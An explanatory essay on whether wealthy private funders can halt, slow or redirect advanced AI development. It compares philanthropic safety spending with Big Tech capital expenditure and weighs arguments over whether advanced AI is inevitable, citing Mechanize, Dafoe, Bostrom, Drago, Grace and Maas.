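# Can wealthy private funders slow or stop the development of AI?

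## The question, the money and the ways a funder can act

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and sell access to it. For about a decade, a small number of rich people and foundations have funded work on the dangers of AI, especially the danger that systems more capable than their makers will escape human control. Most of these funders pay for research into making AI safe. Some also want to delay advanced AI, and a few want to prevent it altogether. People who follow the field disagree about whether private money can do either, and about what it could still achieve if, as many technologists believe, somebody will build advanced AI anyway.

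### Halting, slowing and redirecting

Halting a technology means preventing anyone from building it, slowing it means delaying its arrival, and redirecting it means changing which version arrives first. For example, a funder might try to ensure that models whose makers can inspect them and switch them off arrive before models that nobody can inspect or switch off.

These aims differ in how much a funder must achieve to succeed. A halt fails if even one capable company or state continues. Slowing development can succeed partially, and a single year may matter to someone who expects safety researchers to use it well. But nobody can observe a delay directly. Anyone who claims one has to estimate what would have happened without the funder's action, and such estimates are easy to get wrong. Redirecting development can succeed completely without changing when advanced AI arrives.

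A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop on a line of work, usually for a limited time, which slows the technology overall. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that governments and companies should be able to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI if they need to, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That ability would make a moratorium possible, but somebody would still have to declare one.

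Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the largest individual donors in the field, sorts his own priorities along similar lines. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes his two lists. Tallinn's "restrictive" efforts include certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees with a veto over large releases, and global off-switches. His "constructive" efforts are attempts to make AI go well, given that it may be coming regardless, for example through safety specifications that people can read and check. The lists only roughly separate measures that would slow AI from those that would not. The restrictive list includes a rule that makes companies tell users when they are talking to a machine, which would delay little. The constructive list includes hardware that shuts itself down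 under set conditions, which a regulator could use to stop a training run.

### Who counts as a private funder

Here, a private funder means a person, family, foundation or pooled fund that spends its own money without needing a financial return. The largest in AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds about $10 billion, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion across all causes, according to Observer, a New York news outlet. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, researches and recommends their grants. Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose outside evaluators advise him on whom to support.

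The definition leaves out governments and venture capital funds, both of which now matter in the same field. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of where the field's money and attention went, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and counts about $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups.

Some funders also have a financial stake in AI. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and, according to Shapira, is now one of its largest shareholders. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, technically fits the definition but is an unusual case because its wealth grows as the company succeeds.

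### What a frontier model takes to build

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Training uses an enormous number of calculations to adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and similar chips then run the finished model for customers. The chips sit in data centres that need electricity, cooling and fast networks. Researchers and engineers design the system and prepare the data. The money for all this comes from revenue or outside investors.

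Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $51.4 billion of capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets) for the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and 35% on data centres, which last seven to forty years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes these figures from the company's results, which also show $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Even if a funder persuaded Alphabet's board to change course, a great deal of spending would already be under contract.

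Fitzgerald collects the companies' guidance for full-year 2026 spending as of late October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from roughly $640 billion at the start of the year. All four expect to spend more in 2027.

Until recently the companies could pay such bills from their ordinary business. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish summary of their accounts, reports that the four invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion of cash from operations. A year earlier the cash had exceeded the investment by $144 billion. That surplus is nearly gone, and the companies have begun to turn to outside capital. Meanwhile, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said "We still have demand that exceeds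 supply," in remarks quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft had trimmed its forecast because suppliers delivered capacity late.

### What philanthropy spends

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

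The best list for the whole field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that hosts public grant proposals. The totals below are sums of the thirteen rows in its table.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
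| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Sum | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The table's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because Manifund adds up two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, which together cover more than technical safety, security and field-building. The table also counts some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. However, the table understates giving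 by omitting several funders, including the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.08 million of grants in 2025. A total between $1.5 billion and $2 billion for 2026 seems a fairly safe estimate if funders carry out their plans for the year.

The four companies' investment of $720 to $740 billion is about 390 to 400 times the year's philanthropic total of $1.85 billion. At that rate, they invest the equivalent of the philanthropic total in roughly 22 hours.

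The four companies' capital expenditure includes more than spending on AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and about a third of its third-quarter investment was outside its cloud business. Cutting a third from all four companies' spending, which is surely too much, would still leave a ratio of about 260 to 1. The total also excludes researchers' salaries and spending by other companies that build data centres. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

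The ratio is falling. Philanthropic money more than triples between the two columns of the table, while the four companies' investment in the first nine months of 2026 rose by 93% on the year before. But the gap in dollars still grew by more than $200 billion.

### Five ways to act

Funders do not have to outspend the companies, which would be out of reach at a ratio of 400 to 1. They can use money in several ways, and the costs differ enormously. A funder can withhold or withdraw capital; buy out people, chips or firms; buy a stake with voting rights; pay for research and alternatives; or pay for advocacy and politics.

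Withholding capital works only when a company needs the funder's money. Young companies do, and Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic early enough that refusing might have made a difference. A company that pays for data centres from its own sales doesn't need a philanthropist's money. The recent squeeze on cash gives philanthropists little extra leverage because the sums involved are so large. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Each sum is more than eight times Good Ventures' entire endowment.

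Buying out means paying researchers to leave, buying chips in order to leave them idle, or buying a company in order to close it. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, is a mild version of paying researchers to leave. It offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and Coefficient Giving says that staff at frontier companies are among those who could do more good by starting their own projects. If a funder spent the entire $1.85 billion on chips, it would match only five or six days of Alphabet's spending on servers and networking equipment at the company's third-quarter rate.

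Buying a stake in a very large company is no cheaper. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in late October when its shares fell by almost 13%, which implies it was still worth more than $3 trillion. One per cent of its shares would therefore cost over $30 billion, three times what Good Ventures holds, and would carry few votes. Funders could afford stakes in smaller private companies. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity businesses, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds.

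Philanthropic money goes furthest in research, relative to the size of the field. Universities and non-profits need salaries and computing time, and a grant of $100 million can create a major institution. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. "Alternatives" covers work that gives developers or society something else to use, such as tools for checking a model's behaviour or computing capacity for science. Observer reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, and his wife Lori had donated computing capacity worth $108.3 million to universities and non-profits by mid-May 2026.

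Advocacy is the cheapest way for a funder to act, because a campaign tries to get governments to use powers that no private budget could buy. It also has well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### How much of the money aims at slowing AI

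Very little of this money is meant to slow AI development. The biggest recent commitments that Coefficient Giving lists all pay for research or researchers. Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, gets $160 million for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that might deceive their users, gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI gets $68 million over three years to measure AI progress. This work might change the direction of AI development, and a discovery or warning might one day persuade somebody to stop, but none of these grants is intended to delay AI.

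Tallinn's fund is the best place to look for money with that purpose, because he names restrictions among his priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million of grants by recipient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, is the clearest case of a recipient that wants to stop development. It received $1.607 million, just under 5% of the round, and most of that was a matching pledge, payable only as other donors gave. The list does not include PauseAI or ControlAI, two groups that campaign against the race to build such systems.

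A looser count that includes four groups that lobby for AI laws (the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project) raises the share to about 14%. That count is generous, because much of what such groups ask for is disclosure and outside audits, which would have little effect on the pace of development.

The campaigners' own budgets are tiny. In its fundraising appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, PauseAI US projected spending of $440,000 with a staff of three and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. One organiser writes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that a first cold email took about six hours, and that they went into a first meeting with a politician's staffer with almost nothing to draw on.

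These numbers allow only a rough estimate for the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant and PauseAI US's whole budget together come to about $2 million, less than half of one per cent of the $566 million for 2025. That share is too low, because such groups have other donors. Applying the looser 14% to all funders gives about $80 million, which is almost certainly too high, because the largest funder strongly favours research. A few per cent is a reasonable guess. At 3%, funders would put about $55 million into slowing AI in 2026, or one dollar for every $13,000 that the four companies invest.

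### Four positions

People draw different conclusions from these sums. Those who hold the inevitability thesis say that somebody will build a technology once it is possible and useful, so a funder who stays out of advanced AI or tries to block it changes little except who builds it. Others answer that societies have held back technologies before, sometimes for decades, and that even a few years' delay would be very valuable. Supporters of differential technology development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) expect advanced AI to arrive roughly on schedule and want to use money to influence which technologies arrive before it. Critics of the funders argue that those concerned about safety have helped build the companies they fear, or that a few rich people should not set the pace of a technology that will affect everyone.

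## The case that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone funds

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical limits and economic incentives have more or less fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can hold the water back for a time, but it will eventually reach the valley floor. In their view, nobody can choose whether machines will one day do all human work, and a company can only speed up the change or wait for others to bring it about.

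If they are right, a private funder who refuses to invest in AI, pays researchers to quit or campaigns for a ban cannot prevent advanced AI from arriving. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, which limits what anyone can invent at a given time.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, several people usually work towards the next one, so it arrives even if one of them gives up.
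3. Societies that adopt a much more useful technology outgrow or defeat the societies that refuse it.
4. Advanced AI would be extremely useful in almost every kind of work, and nothing else could take its place.
5. Somebody will therefore build it, unless research stops everywhere.

### Inventions with several inventors

Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or an electric light before they could generate electricity. The magazine Asterisk describes a map of such dependencies throughout history, which so far covers more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links between them. In one chain, the astronomer Pierre Janssen put the turning mechanism of a Colt revolver into a camera and photographed Venus crossing the sun in 1874. His device inspired the "photographic gun" of the scientist Étienne-Jules Marey, which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera. The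 map's maker searched Wikipedia for inventions described as growing out of earlier ones, so the method was certain to find dependencies, but few people would dispute that they are common.

Dependence explains why an invention could not have come sooner, but not why it came at all. Barnett and colleagues address the second question with examples of inventors who made the same thing without knowing of each other. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his own in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer notified the patent office of an almost identical design.

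*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611, for example. The list also includes the telephone, by Bell and Gray, and the aluminium process, by Hall, Héroult and a third claimant. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, the sociologist Robert K. Merton treats multiple discovery as the normal pattern in science and calls discoveries that happened only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation."

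Whole societies can also arrive at the same solutions separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies find it because the alternatives work less well. They compare this to biology, where vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

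### What happens to societies that refuse

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restrained some technologies. They think nuclear power was restrained because other fuels were available, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anybody an advantage. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers large, quick advantages that nothing else can provide, as nuclear weapons did.

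They add three more cases. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad, where they helped start new industries. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages. That policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

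They argue that AI has even larger advantages because a machine could in principle perform any task. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a fully autonomous robot does not need the person, so a manufacturer could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, so they expect companies and countries that keep people in charge of each task to lose to those that do not.

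A general theory of why useful technologies spread underlies these cases. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, and a weaker form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum counts for more. Scholars of technology mostly use "determinist" as a term of abuse. The political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks the view deserves to be taken more seriously, and proposes a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, that could make it true under some conditions.

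Competition between societies spreads useful technologies much as natural selection spreads useful traits. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt. Some technologies make a society richer or stronger in war, and its rivals must then copy them or lose trade, influence and perhaps territory. After enough rounds, the societies that remain have all adopted roughly the same useful technologies, whatever their citizens would have preferred. The process does not depend on any particular inventor.

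Adaptationism also implies that determinism should fail where competition is weak, because other factors, such as the interests of powerful groups or the customs of a country, then decide which technologies survive. Dafoe therefore thinks that determinists and their opponents, who stress social choice, can each be right at a different scale. Over centuries and across many competing states, selection has time to remove unusual choices, but a single firm can make an unusual choice for years and survive.

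The effect of faster growth depends heavily on the period. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2% to 10% a year. After two years its economy is only about 16% larger than its neighbour's, a gap that a cautious government could easily accept. After twenty years it is four and a half times as large. Private funders plan over years and mostly try to influence a few companies or one government at a time, and Dafoe's mechanism is weakest at that scale.

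Some people, however, expect advanced AI to raise growth far above 10%. If the adopting country grew by 50% a year, its economy would be more than three times as large as its neighbour's after three years. Selection that once took generations would then take a few years. Dafoe's long run could be a decade or a century away, depending on how fast AI can transform an economy, and economists disagree widely about that.

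His mechanism also favours whatever wins wars and markets, which may make people's lives worse. Somebody could accept the whole argument and still regard advanced AI as a disaster. Barnett and colleagues think people should welcome full automation, and they offer the separate argument that this claim requires.

### The condition that research continues

The most careful version of this thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The condition concerns research and development in general, most of which would continue under a ban on AI alone. Because the conjecture sets no date, it is consistent with a temporary ban on advanced AI. A permanent ban would make it false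 if other research continued and AI would have provided some important capability that nothing else could.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use Bostrom's caution to distinguish two groups among people who expect AI to transform society, one more confident and one more cautious. The first group treats the transformation as certain. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, for example, wrote in 1983 that a leap beyond human intelligence was coming, and that the technical route to it was unpredictable but unimportant. Ten years later he added that so much depends on building superhuman machines first that competitors will stop at nothing to do it. Bostrom, in the second group, thinks the transformation requires present trends to continue and superhuman AI to be technically feasible. He considers both conditions likely but not guaranteed.

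Fisher and Severini doubt that anybody can be sure of either. They attribute much of the confidence to the habit of extrapolating growth curves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil is seeing the steep middle of a single curve that will flatten. But Modis has also misjudged where a curve would flatten. He once projected that internet use would level off at about 72%, and it is now around 92% in the United States and still rising.

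They also cite economic research suggesting that research productivity may halve roughly every 13 years, so that each further advance takes more people and money than the last. If advances become more expensive, further progress in AI depends on somebody continuing to pay for it, which defenders of the inevitability thesis seldom discuss. So far AI companies have paid, spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An invention that two men could make in their workshops in 1886 did not depend on stock market investors continuing to fund it.

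The possible slowdown in research is an average across many fields, and AI could be an exception, especially if AI systems take over much of the research. Fisher and Severini's doubts are therefore a better reason to be less certain of the forecast than to reject it. A funder who thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI will eventually be built, rather than 100%, would still plan on its arrival.

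### What multiple invention proves

The evidence about multiple inventors suggests that the world would probably have got the telephone in 1876 even if Bell had died in 1875. Similarly, a philanthropist who persuades one laboratory to close should expect advanced AI to arrive at about the same time anyway, provided that others are working on the same problem with similar means.

Evidence that a field can advance without any one team is much weaker evidence that nobody can delay the whole field. Suppose ten teams are trying to build something. Each would need 20 years on average if it worked alone, and their chances of success are independent and stay the same from year to year. The average wait until the first team succeeds is then 20 divided by 10, or two years. If one team leaves, the wait rises to 20 divided by 9, which adds less than three months. If all ten teams work at half speed,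 the wait doubles to four years. With only two teams, losing one has the same effect as halving the speed of both, and raises the average wait from 10 years to 20.

These numbers are only an illustration, because real laboratories copy one another and draw on the same suppliers. But the arithmetic separates two questions that the historical cases don't distinguish, which are whether one developer can be replaced and whether a shared shortage could stop all of them. Hall was dispensable because Héroult existed, but that doesn't show what would have happened if electricity had been scarce in both countries.

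The 1922 list has further limits as a guide to AI. Most of its entries are scientific or mathematical results, such as logarithms and the conservation of energy, which one person could reach with modest equipment. Ogburn and Thomas also acknowledge that historians dispute some of the claims and that in several cases one inventor's contribution was more complete than another's. Some of the paired discoveries were decades apart. The list credits the achromatic lens, which reduces coloured fringes in telescopes, to one inventor in 1729 and another in 1758. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists reached them again in 1900.

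Mendel's case supports both sides. Three people reached his results in a single year, as believers in inevitability would predict. But biology had gone without those results for 35 years after Mendel found them, and a delay that long in AI would be an enormous success for anyone who wants more time for safety research.

Barnett and colleagues give a more recent example. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a language model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap fits their view that inventions follow quickly once the conditions for them exist. Unlike the discovery of electricity, however, this condition depended on companies continuing to buy chips, and with less investment it would have been met later. The example shows that developers act quickly when they can afford to, but it doesn't show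 how much the date depended on who was paying.

### Technologies that nobody built

Inventions can also fail to appear when everything they need is available. One example on Asterisk's map is the hourglass. It works on the same principle as the water clock, which Egyptians had at least 3,500 years ago, and it needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, so apparently nobody made one for about thirteen centuries after it became possible.

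Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, collects more such cases in *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to Mechanize. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also cites a Greek machine for tracking the heavens, which had no equal in complexity for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, whose recipe later builders lost for nearly two millennia.

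These cases refute the claim that societies always find and use the best available solution, but they are weaker evidence against the prediction that advanced AI will be built. The Aztecs could go without carts partly because no neighbour with carts was threatening them, whereas the United States and China constantly watch each other's AI laboratories. Only one developer has to succeed for advanced AI to exist. Both sides rely heavily on examples from isolated societies, which are a poor model of an industry whose members publish research, hire one another's staff and buy the same chips.

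Drago's better objection is that Barnett and colleagues narrow their thesis until no possible history could count against it. They begin with the claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions exist, but when they reach the exceptions, they limit it to technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage. They can then say that any technology people build had a decisive advantage, and that any technology people don't build had an advantage that was too small or too slow, or hasn't had enough time.

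The complaint is fair about the past cases. Defenders of the thesis could repair it by saying beforehand which technologies qualify and by when they should appear. Barnett and colleagues do half of this for AI. They claim that its advantages are decisive and that no country will forgo them for long, but they do not say how long, so a 50-year moratorium would be consistent with their claim.

Their choice of cases has a related weakness. They cite four failures of restraint (nuclear weapons, printing, machinery exports and encryption) and two partial successes, which they explain away. Six cases chosen by people with a thesis to defend cannot show how often restraint fails. A fair test would list technologies that were feasible, useful and under some pressure to stop, without looking at the outcomes, and then count how many were stopped. Such a list is hard to make because successful inventions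 become famous, while projects abandoned early leave few traces. Believers in inevitability can reply that a discovery with only one recorded inventor proves little either, since nobody needs to reinvent something widely known. Both points are correct, so lists of examples cannot settle the matter for either side.

### Copying a technology and developing one

The printing press, British machinery and encryption are less relevant to AI than they seem, because in each case the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to stop other people from copying or using it. The Catholic monarchies wanted to control what printers published. Britain wanted to keep other countries from getting its machines, but went on building them at home. American officials were trying to restrict software that anyone could send abroad at almost no cost.

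If a developer publishes a finished AI model's internal numbers, copies will spread as copies of encryption software do, and no funder or government is likely to get them all back. But the dispute over slowing AI is mostly about models that do not exist yet. Developing those takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that are visible from space. Secretly building a data centre that uses as much power as a city is much harder than smuggling the designs for a machine such as a loom.

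British machinery is the closest of the three cases to AI, because it involved bulky equipment and skilled workers. The export ban eventually failed, but Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how long it delayed foreign industry. That estimate would be more useful to a funder than knowing that the ban failed, since a list of technologies that spread regardless doesn't distinguish a policy that held for thirty years from one that held for thirty days.

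The three cases still give one reason to doubt that private funders could slow or stop AI. The people who failed to contain these technologies had courts, customs officers and prisons. A foundation has none of these, so it would have to persuade a government to use its own.

### How much a delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues claim that nobody can forgo a transformative technology altogether, but they concede that delaying one or regulating its use may be possible. So even if they are right, they have ruled out only a permanent halt. A funder who wants five more years for safety research can agree that advanced AI will eventually be built and still spend money on delaying it.

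They oppose delay for a different reason. They expect full automation to do great good, and argue that it could bring material abundance, relief from chronic pain, and medical cures that extend billions of lives. Each year of delay would then harm the people who die or suffer during that year. This is a serious argument, but it concerns the value of AI and gets no support from the claim that AI is inevitable.

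People who agree about the history of aluminium can still disagree about whether to delay AI, because they may weigh the harm of waiting differently against the dangers it might reduce. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save 1% of the people now alive in each year that it is available, but might also kill everyone. A year's delay would then save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by two percentage points, but not if it lowered it by only half a point. Counting future generations would give the catastrophe far more weight, which favours delay. Doubting that an extra year of research would reduce the danger favours going ahead.

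If advanced AI is certain to come, funders can at most delay it. A funder who pays for delay gains little beyond the extra years unless they also pay for something useful to be done in that time.

### A belief that can make itself true

Merton, whose remark about multiple discoveries supports the inevitability thesis, also described one way the thesis could mislead. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, people make a belief come true by acting on it. Jedlička gives the standard example of a financially sound bank that fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their savings.

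A belief that AI is inevitable could work similarly. A company that expects its rivals to build superhuman AI whatever it does has a reason to try to build it first. If its rivals think the same way, they all continue, and each can point to the others as evidence that nobody could have stopped. Fisher and Severini argue that people's expectation that AI will transform society creates this kind of competitive pressure to move first.

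The comparison with a bank run is imperfect. Depositors gain nothing from a run if the bank is sound, so a credible reassurance can end it. But the first company to build very capable AI may make a fortune whether or not anyone thinks the technology is inevitable. Changing people's beliefs would therefore remove only part of the pressure to build it. Many people would also have to change their beliefs at once, because a company that stops believing AI is inevitable still faces rivals that believe it is.

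Jedlička reports the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as something that opens a door, though people still decide whether to walk through it. People also decide earlier whether to make the invention at all, and those who want it can hire others to make it. This earlier decision matters more for funders, because somebody has to provide the money to make the invention.

Beliefs about inevitability affect governments too. Dotson (2015), one of several scholars who study how people come to see particular technologies as unavoidable, connects the question to "permissionless innovation," the idea that inventors should not need approval in advance. For AI, the most direct evidence comes from the United States Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee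 held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped the statements into three recurring themes: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that American companies were building it in line with American values, and that AI is inevitable.

William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, with building it in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach observes that both options assume AI will be built. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' proposal to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that Blumenthal treated a law to slow AI as impossible because he believed its development was inevitable.

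That conclusion goes a little beyond Blumenthal's words. He predicted that a pause would not happen, but he did not say that Congress could not order one, and his complaint about the gold rush was that it had no rules. He also chaired a hearing called "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence," so he plainly did not think all legislation pointless. The hearings do show that the belief that AI was inevitable removed laws to slow development from serious consideration, while laws on how companies use and sell AI were still considered. It is harder to say how much the belief contributed, because Leach did not compare these hearings with others in which nobody called AI inevitable, and senators may have had other reasons to reject a pause, such as concern about China.

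Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Its representatives present AI as unstoppable, yet warn that regulation could easily hold it back. A company could consistently hold both views if it believes that the world will get advanced AI anyway, but that strict American rules would let another country get it first. Still, anyone who makes both claims has admitted that laws can slow the companies they cover. Whether AI as a whole would slow down depends on how quickly companies elsewhere could catch up.

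### Does it matter that Mechanize sells automation?

Mechanize stands to gain if people accept its founders' argument. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable." Drago thinks the founders make the argument in order to recruit. Talented researchers are scarce, he says, and those who believe that full automation is coming anyway will feel less responsible for helping to build it. He also argues that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it, and he compares the founders to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet calling for it.

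This last charge fails because a person can consistently believe that somebody will build a railway to the coast and still want to own it or have it finished sooner. A commercial motive also doesn't make historical facts false. Bell and Gray filed on the same day, and sociologists with no commercial interest in automation were listing such cases in 1922. Dafoe's mechanism doesn't depend on Mechanize's claims either.

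The founders' financial interest matters more where readers have to rely on their judgement. They chose which cases of restraint to include, and they decided that AI's advantages are quick and overwhelming while cloning's are not. They also assessed the benefits of automation but said almost nothing about its dangers. Readers have good reason to want a second opinion on these judgements from someone who does not profit from the answer.

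The job advertisement is also hard to reconcile with the essay's more sweeping claims. Mechanize is hiring because it expects additional engineers to make full automation arrive sooner. If they can, the date depends partly on how many capable people work on the problem, and an engineer who turns the job down delays the work slightly, at least until the company finds someone as good.

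## The case that technologies can be held back for long enough to matter

Even the founders of Mechanize concede that people may be able to delay a technology, though not to forgo it for good. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asks why so few people who fear AI have tried to slow it. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. She had watched colleagues spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superhuman machine while dismissing any attempt to slow the field as hopeless, and she thinks they were more ambitious about the first project than the second. She guesses that slowing AI is probably a good idea, but insists only that nobody has good grounds for ruling it out.

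### How strong economic pressure is

Small obstacles often outweigh large rewards in practice. Grace thinks people instead treat the profit motive as if it were unlimited, which would make a law that misses some projects worthless and a temporary delay pointless. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back.

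When people do try to hold back a technology, they can delay it for decades. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list of valuable technologies that people slowed over safety or ethics also includes fracking, genetically modified food and early recombinant DNA experiments. She presents the list as guesses, and it has the same flaw as Mechanize's examples, because someone with a thesis chose the cases. But Grace has less to prove than Mechanize, since a few solid cases can show that long delays happen, though not how often.

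Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for such cases more systematically and reports about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). In one, people in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In another, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing.

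The technologies in Maas's cases stalled for many reasons, but seldom because people feared harm. Some of his explanations are also doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the masculine image of petrol engines, when poor batteries seem enough to explain it. But he makes a good point that people forget abandoned projects, so they probably underestimate how often restraint succeeds.

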